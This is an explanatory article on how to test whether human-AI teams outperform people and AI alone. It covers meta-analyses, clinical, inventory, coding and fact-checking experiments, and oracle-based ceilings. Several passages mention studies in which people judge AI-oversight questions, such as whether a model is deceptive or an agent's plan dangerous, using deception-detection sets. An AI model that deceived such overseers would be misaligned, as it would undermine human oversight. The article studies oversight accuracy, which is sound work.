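Xu and colleagues collected at least three human answers to every question, then scored both the individual answers and the majority answer. On Hidden Agenda, a set of questions about detecting deception, individuals scored 77.8%, the majority 83.3% and the AI, GPT-5-mini, 81.7%. A team scoring 82.5% would beat the AI and the individual score, but not the majority score. Using the majority score also makes the humans, rather than the AI, the better member of the team. The test set had 60 questions, so the majority beat the AI by one question, 50 to 49.

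The choice between analyzing individual answers and majority answers also affected significance. Xu and colleagues examined 122 questions on which the AI had the lowest confidence. When they analyzed individual answers, the combinations of human and AI were significantly more accurate than people alone and than the AI alone (p < 0.001). When they analyzed majority answers, no difference was significant. One likely reason is that a majority vote combines several answers to a question into one, which leaves fewer data points.

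The human baseline can reasonably be either one person's score or the majority vote of three people. If the team contains one person, one person is the fairer comparison, since three people cost three times as much. If the organization already uses panels of three, the majority vote is the better comparison, because the team would replace the panel.

A team can beat the average person and still do worse than the best one, and an employer who knew who the best people were could give all the work to them. But the top score in a single experiment is also a maximum, so it tends to overstate that person's accuracy. If 50 people with an identical true accuracy of 70% each judged 30 cases, luck alone would raise the top score to about 87%. The best person's score is a fair baseline only if it comes from different cases than the ones used to choose that person.

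### People and cases are both samples

The formula above is for independent decisions, which real experiments rarely have. Ten people who judge 20 cases each make 200 decisions, but some people are better than others, so decisions by the same person are correlated. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, each decision is worth only 1 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) of an independent one. With a ρ of only 0.05, the 200 decisions are equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

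Cases cause the same problem. If 100 people judge the same 30 cases, the human arm has 3,000 decisions but the AI arm has only 30 answers. An AI that gets 22 of the 30 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 56% to 86%, and recruiting more people doesn't narrow that range. The sleep study treated the AI's score as a fixed number, which is reasonable if the question is about those recordings. An organization that wants to know how a team will do on next year's cases should treat the cases as a sample too, and use a statistical model that allows for variation in both people and cases.

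The number of distinct images also affects summaries of the field. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that experiments in their meta-analysis used as few as 15 distinct images and as many as 500. They weighted each result by its variance across participants, as meta-analyses usually do, so an experiment with many people and very few images could count for more than it should.

### Putting different experiments on one scale

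To pool results measured in accuracy points, errors and quality ratings, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the typical spread between people:

g = J × (M_team − M_baseline) / SD

M is a group's average score, and SD is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups. J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1 and equal to about 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Without J, the measure is called Cohen's d and tends to be too large. Suppose 25 teams average 70%, 25 unaided people average 64%, and the standard deviation is 12 points. The 6-point difference is half a standard deviation, and J is 0.98, so g is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

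Both standards use the same formula, with either the human alone or the better solo performer as the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues found a positive pooled g relative to the human alone and a negative one relative to the better performer. Choosing the better performer from the data introduces the maximum bias described above, so g relative to that baseline tends to be somewhat too low in small experiments with closely matched members.

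Hedges' g depends on the spread between people as well as on the gain, which is a drawback for anyone making a decision. A two-point improvement gives a g of about 0.5 if the standard deviation of people's scores is 4 points and about 0.1 if it is 20, but the two points are worth the same to a hospital or a bank in both cases. The cost formula in the previous section requires T − A in plain units, which can't be calculated from g alone.

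The first version of the meta-analysis used a simpler measure, a ratio of means, which is the team's average score divided by the better solo average. A result above 1 meant strong complementarity. According to Nature Human Behaviour's review file, one referee called the ratio "straightforward and elegant", while another advised Vaccaro and colleagues to play it down as a methodological contribution. They replaced it with Hedges' g. A third referee objected that a ratio of averages overlooks rare but disastrous errors, which is true of g as well.

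A ratio is easy to understand, but it changes depending on how the score is expressed. A team with 90% accuracy against an AI with 88% has a ratio of 1.02, which sounds like a 2% improvement, but the team makes 10 errors in a hundred instead of 12, a 17% reduction.

### A real test: ordering stock

*AI Agents for Inventory Control*, the stock-ordering experiment from February 2026, illustrates most of these choices. Its 69 participants played a game in a classroom. In each period, they decided how many units of a product to order, earned a margin on each unit sold, and paid to hold any leftover stock. The score is the total profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand with no leftover stock, so a perfect score of 1 is nearly unreachable.

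The three products were a swimwear item, a blazer and a pair of trousers, with demand taken from sales data of the clothing retailer H&M. Swimwear orders arrived immediately, blazer orders arrived a period late, and a quarter of the trouser orders never arrived. Each participant was assigned each product once and each of three conditions once, in random combinations. Some participants ran out of time, so 187 of a possible 207 games were completed.

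In every period, an operations-research algorithm estimated demand from past sales, calculated a target stock level, and recommended an order. The conditions differed in what they added to the algorithm. The researchers also ran the algorithm and the language model on the same products without people, running the model 100 times on each product.

| Arrangement | Role in the test | Average score |
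|---|---|---|
| Algorithm only | none | 0.376 |
| Person decides, seeing the algorithm's recommendation | human alone | 0.466 |
| Language model decides, seeing the algorithm's recommendation | AI alone | 0.482 |
| Person decides, seeing both recommendations and the model's reasoning | team | 0.534 |
| Language model decides, and a person can give it guidance every four periods | alternative form of team | 0.464 |

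*AI Agents for Inventory Control* counts a person with the algorithm as "human alone" because many companies already have software that recommends orders and staff who make the final decision. That is the right baseline for such companies. But the experiment didn't measure people without the algorithm, so it can't show whether a person gains from the algorithm and language model together.

The team outperformed both the human alone and the language model alone. In a regression that allowed for differences between participants and between products, the team's performance was 0.0675 higher than the human's (standard error 0.0185, one-sided p = 0.00025). A second regression compared the team with the language model and gave p = 0.000009. The researchers had registered their hypotheses beforehand.

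They then estimated the team's gain over its better member for each product and averaged the results. The average gain was 0.0496 (0.5338 for the team against 0.4842 for the better member). Expressing this as a 10% gain in effect uses the ratio of means, which Vaccaro and colleagues dropped.

The researchers used a bootstrap to see how much the gain could vary by chance. They drew a new set of participants at random from the real ones 10,000 times, allowing repeats, within each combination of condition and product. This gave a one-sided p value of 0.0001.

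The bootstrap accounts for variation across people but not across products, because the same three products were used throughout. The result is therefore strong evidence that similar students would achieve the gain on these products, but much weaker evidence that the gain would carry over to other products. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* also shows how much the product can matter. In separate tests on 400 real-data problems with reliable deliveries, having the model forecast demand and the algorithm place the order scored 0.537, compared with 0.525 for the version used as "AI alone". Two of the three classroom products had reliable deliveries, so a slightly stronger AI baseline may have been available. The difference of 0.012 is small compared with the gain of 0.05 and probably wouldn't overturn the result.

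The word "team" can mislead. In the last row of the table, the same people and the same model scored slightly below both the human alone and the AI alone when the person's role was to guide rather than decide.

### Did any individual benefit?

Strong complementarity can hold on average even if no person working with the AI beats both their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose half of a company's staff score 60% alone, the other half score 90%, and the AI scores 80%. The human average is 75%, so the AI is the better member. If the weaker half copies the AI and the stronger half ignores it, they score 80% and 90%, for an average of 85%. That is five points above the AI, so strong complementarity holds, although each person only matched the better of their own solo score and the AI's.

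The company still gains the five points. It could get the same result without any collaboration, though, by giving the weaker half's work to the AI. To separate the two situations, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* defines an effect for each person i, using the same letters as before:

CEᵢ = Tᵢ − max(Hᵢ, A)

No participant played the same product both with and without the language model, so this can't be calculated for any one person. Its average can be estimated by raising every human-alone score below the AI's to the AI's level, then subtracting the average of the resulting scores from the team's average. The estimates were 0.048 for the swimwear, −0.012 for the blazer and 0.022 for the trousers, and only the first had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Their simple average is about 0.019, well under half of the 0.0496 found for the group. Some of that shortfall may be the maximum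 bias again, because one person's score in one game is noisy and a lucky game raises the score the team has to beat.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* also calculates a minimum for the share of people who benefit from working with the AI. For example, if 80% of people would score at or below some threshold using the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 30% of team players do, then working with the AI must have lifted at least 50% of people above that threshold. The largest such gap across all thresholds is the best available lower bound. It was 60.5% for the swimwear, 30.2% for the blazer and 35.9% for the trousers, and every confidence interval excluded zero.

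This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest gap between two samples is almost never zero. The experiment had about 21 people for each combination of product and condition. Two groups of 21 from the same population would show a largest gap of about 17 points on average, and somewhat less here because many of the adjusted scores tie at the AI's level. The swimwear result is well above that. For the trousers and the blazer, where the blazer's average individual effect was slightly negative, the share of people who gained could be much smaller than the bounds suggest.

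## What do experiments find when both tests are applied?

On average, people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this by collecting experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported all three of H, A and T. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those papers described 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes because many tested several kinds of team or used several measures of performance.

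On average, human-AI teams met the weak standard by outperforming the human alone (pooled g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They missed the strong standard, performing worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by a small but statistically significant margin (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). No single result accounts for this shortfall, as the estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when the researchers left out one effect size, experiment or paper at a time.

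### The result depends on who is better alone

The average combines two opposite results. In experiments where the human alone beat the AI alone, teams beat both (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66). In experiments where the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37), although they beat the unaided humans by 0.74.

The average team scored 0.74 above the human and 0.54 below the AI, which puts it a little less than 60% of the way from one to the other. This figure is approximate because each g is divided by its own standard deviation. A person who accepted the AI's answer on a random 60% of cases would score about the same, so these experiments give no sign that, on average, people chose well when to accept advice. The other group of experiments, where the AI was weaker than the human, does give such a sign, because copying the AI at random would have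 lowered people's scores.

A weakness of this comparison is that experiments with a stronger AI also differ from the rest in their tasks, participants and designs. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern within one experiment. Their participants came from Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled. Each person did 150 trials, first alone and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. The AI had three versions, which were equally accurate overall but made different kinds of mistakes.

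Novices improved with the AI's help but did not reach its accuracy. The most skilled participants generally did as well as they had alone, or better. Results varied most among people about as accurate as the AI, with the recommendations helping some and hurting others. The task and the AI's accuracy were the same for everyone, so differences between tasks can't explain this pattern. Practice may explain part of the gains, because the unaided trials always came first.

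### Decisions and creative work

Vaccaro and colleagues also split the results by type of task. On decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than their better member (g = −0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). On creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes small losses. The difference between the two types was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

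About 85% of the 370 effect sizes came from decision tasks and only 34 from creation tasks. The claim that people and AI do better together at creative work rests on those 34. They show that creation tasks went better than decision tasks, but not that creative teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone.

Several factors that researchers had tested for years made no significant difference, including whether the AI explained its answer, whether it displayed its confidence, and whether participants were experts or crowdworkers.

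### How far to trust the averages

The experiments' results vary far more than chance would produce. I², the percentage of the variation between results that sampling error can't account for, was 97.7% for the comparison of the team with its better member and 93.8% for the comparison with the human alone. Because the experiments differ so much, a hospital or bank can't learn much from their average about how its own team will do.

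Vaccaro and colleagues name other limits. The tasks and arrangements researchers choose to study may not resemble how organizations use AI. The experiments also vary in rigor, for example in how they paid participants and checked their attention.

Publication bias is a concern for one of the two averages. If journals prefer striking results, small experiments will tend to appear in print only when they find large gains. A standard test showed signs of this in the comparison with the human alone (p = 0.002) but not in the comparison with the better member (p = 0.44). The average of 0.64 for the first comparison may therefore be too high. The −0.23 for the second is more reliable, since a preference for positive results would have raised it.

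The biggest limitation now is age, because the search ended in mid-2023 and covered mostly conventional classifiers and predictive models, with few generative systems.

### Bansal's matched teams

Researchers had already observed strong complementarity before the meta-analysis. Bansal and colleagues tabulated seven earlier studies in which teams did worse than the AI alone. They suspected this was partly because the AIs were much better than the people, which left little room for a team to improve on the AI. So they ran an experiment in which the people and the AI were evenly matched.

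The 1,626 participants, recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, each did one of three tasks. In two of the tasks, they judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative; one task used beer reviews and the other used book reviews. In the third, they answered 20 questions from preparation material for the American law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues measured how well people did on the reviews unaided, then picked reviews on which the AI scored 84%, close to the human level. On the law school questions, the AI scored 65%, and people had scored 67% in a pilot.

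Pay depended on accuracy. On the review tasks, participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. They were also told after each answer whether it was correct.

Every kind of team beat both of its members on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. In relative terms, the same kind of help raised people's scores by about 20% on the law school questions and about 2% on the book reviews.

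The researchers mainly wanted to know whether explanations help. Some participants saw the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. Others also saw the case for the runner-up answer, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. In some conditions, a person had written the explanations. None of these explanations made teams significantly more accurate than showing only the AI's confidence. On the beer reviews, the team scored 88% with the simplest explanations and 89% without any. On two of the three tasks, these explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

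This experiment shows that strong complementarity is possible with ordinary people and a fairly simple display, but not how common it is, because the researchers created the conditions for it by choosing the cases and the pay.

### Did the experiments let people learn?

Few experiments in this literature give feedback after every answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis for *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 had any condition in which people learned whether their answers were right. Those 10 supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice beforehand.

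Someone who never learns which answers were right has little chance of finding out when the AI is reliable. Berger and colleagues therefore compared results with and without feedback, measuring each team against its better member. They used Bayesian methods, so each interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team against its better member (g) | 95% interval |
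|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Of these intervals, only the one for teams that got explanations without feedback lies clearly away from zero, and those teams did worse than their better member. Both positive estimates are compatible with no gain. There is stronger evidence that feedback made a difference among experiments with explanations. The data were about 21 times more likely if feedback mattered than if it didn't, and the estimated difference was 0.60, though its interval ran from 0 to 0.94. Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

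The finding is correlational, as Berger and colleagues stress, because none of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Papers that provide feedback may also differ in other ways. For example, Bansal's experiments, which are part of the meta-analysis, gave feedback throughout, and judging by the design of their three tasks, they could account for as many as 11 of the 24 effect sizes in the last row. Their teams also had an AI matched to human accuracy and a bonus for beating it, either of which could have produced the gain.

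Berger and colleagues checked for this sort of confounding by adding the factors from the original meta-analysis to their model one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 versions. This is somewhat reassuring, but 10 papers are too few to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other factors that tend to accompany it. An experiment that randomized feedback would answer the question better than any further reanalysis.

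### The same test on generative AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, preprint, October 2026) repeated the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI. AI agents did most of the work. They followed citations to 15,495 records, screened them, read the promising papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier meta-analysis.

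The averages are similar to those from 2024. Teams did better than the human alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second gap is larger than the 0.23 found in 2024, but the two intervals overlap too much to confidently call this a decline.

These two new figures come from different sets of experiments. The 2024 meta-analysis included only papers with all three arms, whereas *AutoAnalysis* also includes papers that never measured the AI alone. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, can be used to test the strong standard, because the rest don't show whether the team did better than the AI alone. The researchers acknowledge that the few experiments with an AI-alone arm may differ from the rest.

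The new data also cast some doubt on the idea that creative work is special. Generative AI outperformed people mostly on decision tasks and did about as well as they did on creation tasks. The 2024 difference between decision and creation tasks may therefore be partly due to how strong the AI was relative to people. The analyses can't separate the effect of task type from that of relative strength because they test one factor at a time.

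Unlike the earlier null result, *AutoAnalysis* reports a larger gain over the human alone when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002). This is still compatible with Bansal's experiment. If explanations make people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, and the AI performs better than the human, then the team's performance moves closer to the AI's and further above the unaided human's, and it can do so without ever exceeding the AI's.

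The researchers also report better results on both weak and strong complementarity when people and AI divided up the work (p = 0.031 for strong). In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned parts of the task in advance, and their estimate from these was too imprecise to use (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87).

AI agents carried out this meta-analysis, and an agent that misreads a table could enter a wrong effect size that nobody notices. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a second agent, built on a different family of models, check more. They describe their own checks as a sanity check and call for larger independent audits. A gross error in the overall pattern is less likely because it agrees with the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand from different papers.

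### Recent experiments with language models

Individual experiments show more clearly what passing or failing looks like with current kinds of AI. Two of them come from medicine.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, written cases that included images and test results. Participants could list up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if the right one was among them. One group worked without AI, while the other answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise.

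The unaided group got 37.2% right, the assisted group 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%. The assisted group therefore beat the unaided group by 20 points but trailed GPT-5 by almost 20, because clinicians often failed to adopt its correct answers. In 178 responses the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the clinician switched to the right answer in only 85 of them. By contrast, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

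Before seeing any advice, the assisted group scored only 25.4%, well below the unaided group's 37.2%, even though clinicians were assigned to the groups at random. Those who knew help was coming may have put less effort into their first answers, or the groups may have differed. Assistance produced a gain of 20 points over the unaided group and 32 points over the assisted group's own first answers. The smaller figure is safer because it comes from the randomized comparison. The comparison with GPT-5 is less rigorous because its statistical test did not account for each clinician answering several cases.

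In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customized version of GPT assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians using their usual reference sources averaged 75%. Those working with the AI averaged 85% when it gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The AI alone scored 90%.

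Both teams performed worse than the AI alone, though not significantly so, and a trial of this size could have missed a real gap. The trial offers no evidence for strong complementarity and fairly good evidence for weak complementarity.

An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, as described by Bentegeac and colleagues, supports neither weak nor strong complementarity. Access to a language model raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy by only 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, while the model alone beat both groups of doctors by 16 points.

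Outside medicine the results are more mixed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 questions of the kind that people overseeing AI systems have to answer, such as whether a model is being deceptive or whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. In one kind of team, people saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order and with reasons for each. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about.

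People alone scored 62.5%. With Sonnet's help they scored 61.7%, below both their unaided score and Sonnet's own 65.3%, so this team failed both tests. With Gemini's help they scored 64.5%, slightly above both their unaided score and Gemini's own score of about 63.4%.

That lead is fragile. The published accuracies imply that the Gemini team was right and the model wrong on about 8.0% of questions, and that the reverse held on about 6.9%. If every question is treated as independent, the lead of 1.1 points is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Nearly half of the 2-point gain over unaided people came from one set of 120 questions about bias, on which accuracy rose by more than 30 points. The researchers also call these comparisons observational, so the differences between conditions may have causes other than the AI's help.

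The teams were also at a disadvantage because, on two of the eight question sets (over a third of all questions), the AI could search the web when it worked alone but not when it was helping people. A therefore measures a better-equipped system than the one the teams used. That may still be the right baseline for a deployment decision, but it makes the experiment a harsher test of teamwork than it first appears.

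In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) found a large gain in programming. Forty-five experienced developers worked with and without an AI coding assistant on tasks with vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. Developers passed 18.9% of the tasks without the assistant and 31.1% with it, while the language models alone passed 0.7%.

Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to produce this kind of result. They kept a task template only if a widely used model solved no more than 5% of the versions they tried and each of several leading models solved no more than 10%. They also rewarded speed and added tedious work that slows people down. The experiment shows that such tasks exist and that developers with an assistant do better on them than developers or the assistant alone. It can't show what share of ordinary programming such tasks make up.

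Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, reached the strong standard by splitting the cases between people and an AI that was clearly better than them. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI checker, which could search the web, scored 87.7%. Individual people scored 75.1%, and the majority vote of several people scored 80.6%.

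The checker answered each question up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. People decided the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so having people decide them raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = 0.012).

The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it did about as well as any on the same sentences, so some of the 1.6-point gain may be luck. Other cut-offs also beat the AI, which makes this less of a concern. The gain was larger when the people handling the uncertain sentences could see the AI's search results and evidence but not its verdict. Overall accuracy then rose to 91.3%, significantly better than both the AI alone and the same division of work without that help.

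The table sets these results beside those of the stock-ordering experiment described in the previous section, which used a profit score instead of accuracy.

| Experiment | Human alone (H) | AI alone (A) | Team (T) | Weak standard | Strong standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues: kidney diagnosis | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | met | not met |
| Everett and colleagues: general diagnosis | 75% | 90% | 85% or 82% | met | not met |
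| Shi and colleagues: AI oversight, with Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% | not met | not met |
| Shi and colleagues: AI oversight, with Gemini | 62.5% | about 63.4% | 64.5% | ahead, but observational | ahead, but not established |
| Jain and colleagues: fact-checking, cases split | 80.6% (majority vote) | 87.7% | 91.3% | met | met |
| *AI Agents for Inventory Control*: ordering stock | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.534 | met | met |
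| Luo and colleagues: programming | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% | met | met |

The pattern resembles the split in the 2024 meta-analysis. In both medical trials, the AI was at least 15 points ahead of the clinicians, the clinicians made the final decision, and the team scored between the two. When people decided every case, the clear successes came when the two sides were close (stock ordering) or the AI was far behind (programming). A small gap doesn't guarantee success, as the Sonnet team shows. A large AI lead doesn't look promising either, since the best combination that Xu and colleagues tested beat a much stronger AI by less than half a point.

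The fact-checking result is the exception, because the combination beat the AI even though the AI alone was 7 points ahead of people. People answered only the 15% of sentences on which the AI was least sure, and they did better than the AI on those sentences.

Task selection also affects the table. Shi and colleagues, like Luo and colleagues, kept only material that models did poorly on, in their case sets of questions on which a screening model scored below 70%. This leaves room for a team to improve on the AI, which makes sense for studying teamwork, but it also makes A lower than it would be on a typical mix of work. A is also the score that changes fastest. Luo and colleagues tested models from 2025, and a newer one that passed more than 31.1% of their tasks on its own would reverse the result in the last row, unless the developers working with it improved too.

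## How does an oracle combination set a ceiling?

An oracle combination is a hypothetical rule that uses the truth to choose between the human's answer and the AI's, so it is right whenever at least one of them is right. It can't be used in practice because it requires already knowing the truth. Researchers calculate its accuracy, O, after an experiment to find the highest accuracy that any rule for choosing between the two answers could have achieved.

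In the kidney and general diagnosis trials, the team did worse than the AI alone. Perhaps the clinicians knew nothing that the AI had missed, so no way of choosing between their answers could have beaten it. Or perhaps they did know something and the team failed to use it. We need O, as well as H, A and T, to tell which explanation is right.

### Four kinds of case

O comes from a table that sorts the cases by who answered them correctly. Each letter in the table is a share of all cases, so the four shares add up to 1.

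| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | a | c |
| **Human wrong** | b | d |

The human's accuracy is H = a + c and the AI's is A = a + b. The oracle fails only when both are wrong, so

O = a + b + c = 1 − d

Subtracting A from O leaves c, and subtracting H leaves b. The headroom is the oracle's lead over the better member, so it equals the smaller of b and c, which is the share of cases that only the weaker member gets right.

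If the AI is the better member, the headroom is c, the cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. The person's other right answers don't raise the ceiling, because the AI gets those cases right too. Someone who scores 70% may raise the ceiling less than someone who scores 40%, if the second person is right on more of the cases the AI gets wrong.

A real team both gains and loses cases when it overrules its better member. The oracle makes every useful correction and no harmful ones. The capture rate measures how close the team comes to that:

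capture rate = (T − max(H, A)) / (O − max(H, A))

A team that only matches its better member captures 0% of the headroom, and a team that matches the oracle captures 100%. This percentage is negative for a team that does worse than its better member.

### What H and A alone can tell

Many papers report H and A but not the table. Since O = H + A − a, the ceiling then depends on the unknown share a that both get right. That share can't be larger than the smaller of H and A, or smaller than H + A − 1, which puts limits on O:

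max(H, A) ≤ O ≤ min(1, H + A)

O is at its lower limit when the stronger member gets right everything the weaker one does, and at its upper limit when their errors overlap as little as possible. The headroom cannot exceed the stronger member's error rate, so it must shrink as the AI's accuracy approaches 100%.

If the two members' errors are independent, the share that both get right is H × A, and

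O = H + A − HA = 1 − (1 − H)(1 − A)

In the earlier example, H is 80% and A is 88%, so O could be anywhere from 88% to 100%. If their errors were independent, the human and the AI would both be wrong on 20% × 12% = 2.4% of cases, and O would be 97.6%.

Independence is usually too optimistic, since some cases are hard for everyone. If ρ is the error correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and positive when the two tend to fail together, the general formula is

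O = H + A − HA − ρ√(H(1 − H)A(1 − A))

In the example, a correlation of 0.3 lowers the oracle from 97.6% to about 93.7%, and the headroom from 9.6 points to 5.7.

### 952 questions

Xu and colleagues published the counts for this calculation in May 2026. Their best combination of people and GPT-5-mini beat the AI by only 0.4 points. They took 1,886 questions from nine existing sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and detecting deception. They deliberately favored material on which AI does much better than ordinary people.

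The 420 participants had experience evaluating AI output. Each answered about 18 questions and rated their confidence. For each question, the counts below use the participants' majority answer and GPT-5-mini's most common answer out of 20. The researchers dropped one source, a set of factual questions, because the AI got 98.3% of them right, which left at most 1.7 points for improvement. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their methods and tested on the other 952.

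| Who was right | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only the human | 85 | 8.9% |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% |

Adding the rows gives H = 49.9%, A = 68.9% and O = 77.8%. People answered 475 questions correctly, but the AI also got 390 of those right. The remaining 85 questions are the headroom, which is 8.9 points. Allowing for chance in which questions were included in the test, the true figure is probably between 7 and 11 points.

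If the errors had been independent, the two would both have failed on about 148 questions instead of 211, so O would have been 84.4% and the headroom 15.5 points. The actual counts imply a correlation of 0.28 between their errors.

Some of that correlation comes from pooling easy and hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, people scored 12.5% and the AI 19.3%. Both did far better on FACTS Search, where the answers can be found on the web. The next table shows what independent errors would have given within each source.

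| Source | Questions | H | A | O | Headroom | O if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 92.8% | 6.1 | 95.9% |
| QuALITY (questions on long stories) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 89.4% | 8.9 | 92.4% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 68.5% | 6.9 | 73.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 78.4% | 10.2 | 82.3% |
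| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 25.0% | 5.7 | 29.4% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 10.0 | 96.9% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 79.7% | 21.9 | 75.6% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 11.7 | 95.1% |

Combining the last column over all 952 questions gives 80.9%. So roughly half of the gap between 84.4% and the real 77.8% comes from mixing sources of different difficulty, and the rest from people and the AI failing on the same questions within a source. (Xu and colleagues always measure headroom against the AI, which gives 11.7 points for Hidden Agenda. People were the better member there, so the headroom over the better member is 10.0.)

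The human answers may also have been less independent of GPT-5-mini's than they look. Participants could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively. Anyone who consulted a chatbot would have tended to pick up errors like those of GPT-5-mini, which would lower the oracle's accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, the correct answer was always the first option and people chose the first option unusually often, which probably raised the oracle's accuracy.

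### How much of the headroom did the rules capture?

Xu and colleagues tested several combination rules that choose between the human and AI answers by comparing confidence. They first adjusted the reported confidence on the tuning questions so that it matched actual accuracy. One of the two best rules took the human answer if human confidence was above one cut-off and AI confidence was below another, and otherwise kept the AI's answer.

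This rule got 660 questions right, or 69.3%, compared with 656 for the AI alone. Four extra questions out of a possible 85 is a capture rate of 4.7%. The rule chose the human answer on only nine of the 85, so for a net gain of four, it must have rejected the AI's answer on five questions the AI had right.

Better tuning would hardly have helped. Even when the researchers chose the cut-off using the test questions themselves, they reached only 69.5%, which captured 7.1% of the headroom. Confidence did not identify the questions on which people could correct the AI.

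The study had little power to detect so small a gain because the researchers had planned for one like the 1.6 points that Jain and colleagues found. They estimated that they would need 1,500 questions to detect a gain of that size with 90% power, but they tested only 952, and the gain they measured was about a quarter as large. Even if the true gain is larger than measured, the capture rate is low. Nine questions gained and five lost are compatible with a true gain from about −0.4 to 1.2 points, and 1.2 points would be only about 13% of the headroom.

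### Showing people the AI's two best answers

The researchers might have raised the ceiling by helping people. For the 122 test questions on which the AI was least confident, they showed 46 new participants the AI's two most likely answers with a short reason for each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of that gain was on questions that the AI already had right.

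| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw the AI's two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain | 17.4 points (p = 0.006) | 5.3 points (p = 0.21) |

Only the gains in the right-hand column raise the oracle. H rose by 9.9 points, but the oracle for individual answers rose by only 3.3 points, from 49.7% to 53.0%. With majority answers, the oracle fell from 53.3% to 51.6%. The help made people better at the task mainly by making their answers more like the AI's.

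### Lucky guesses count too

The oracle's ceiling also includes lucky guesses. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin will be right on half of the AI's mistakes, so the headroom will be (1 − A)/2 even though the person knows nothing about the task. With k equally tempting options, it will be (1 − A)/k. Adding more guessers raises the ceiling further, and with enough of them it would approach 100%.

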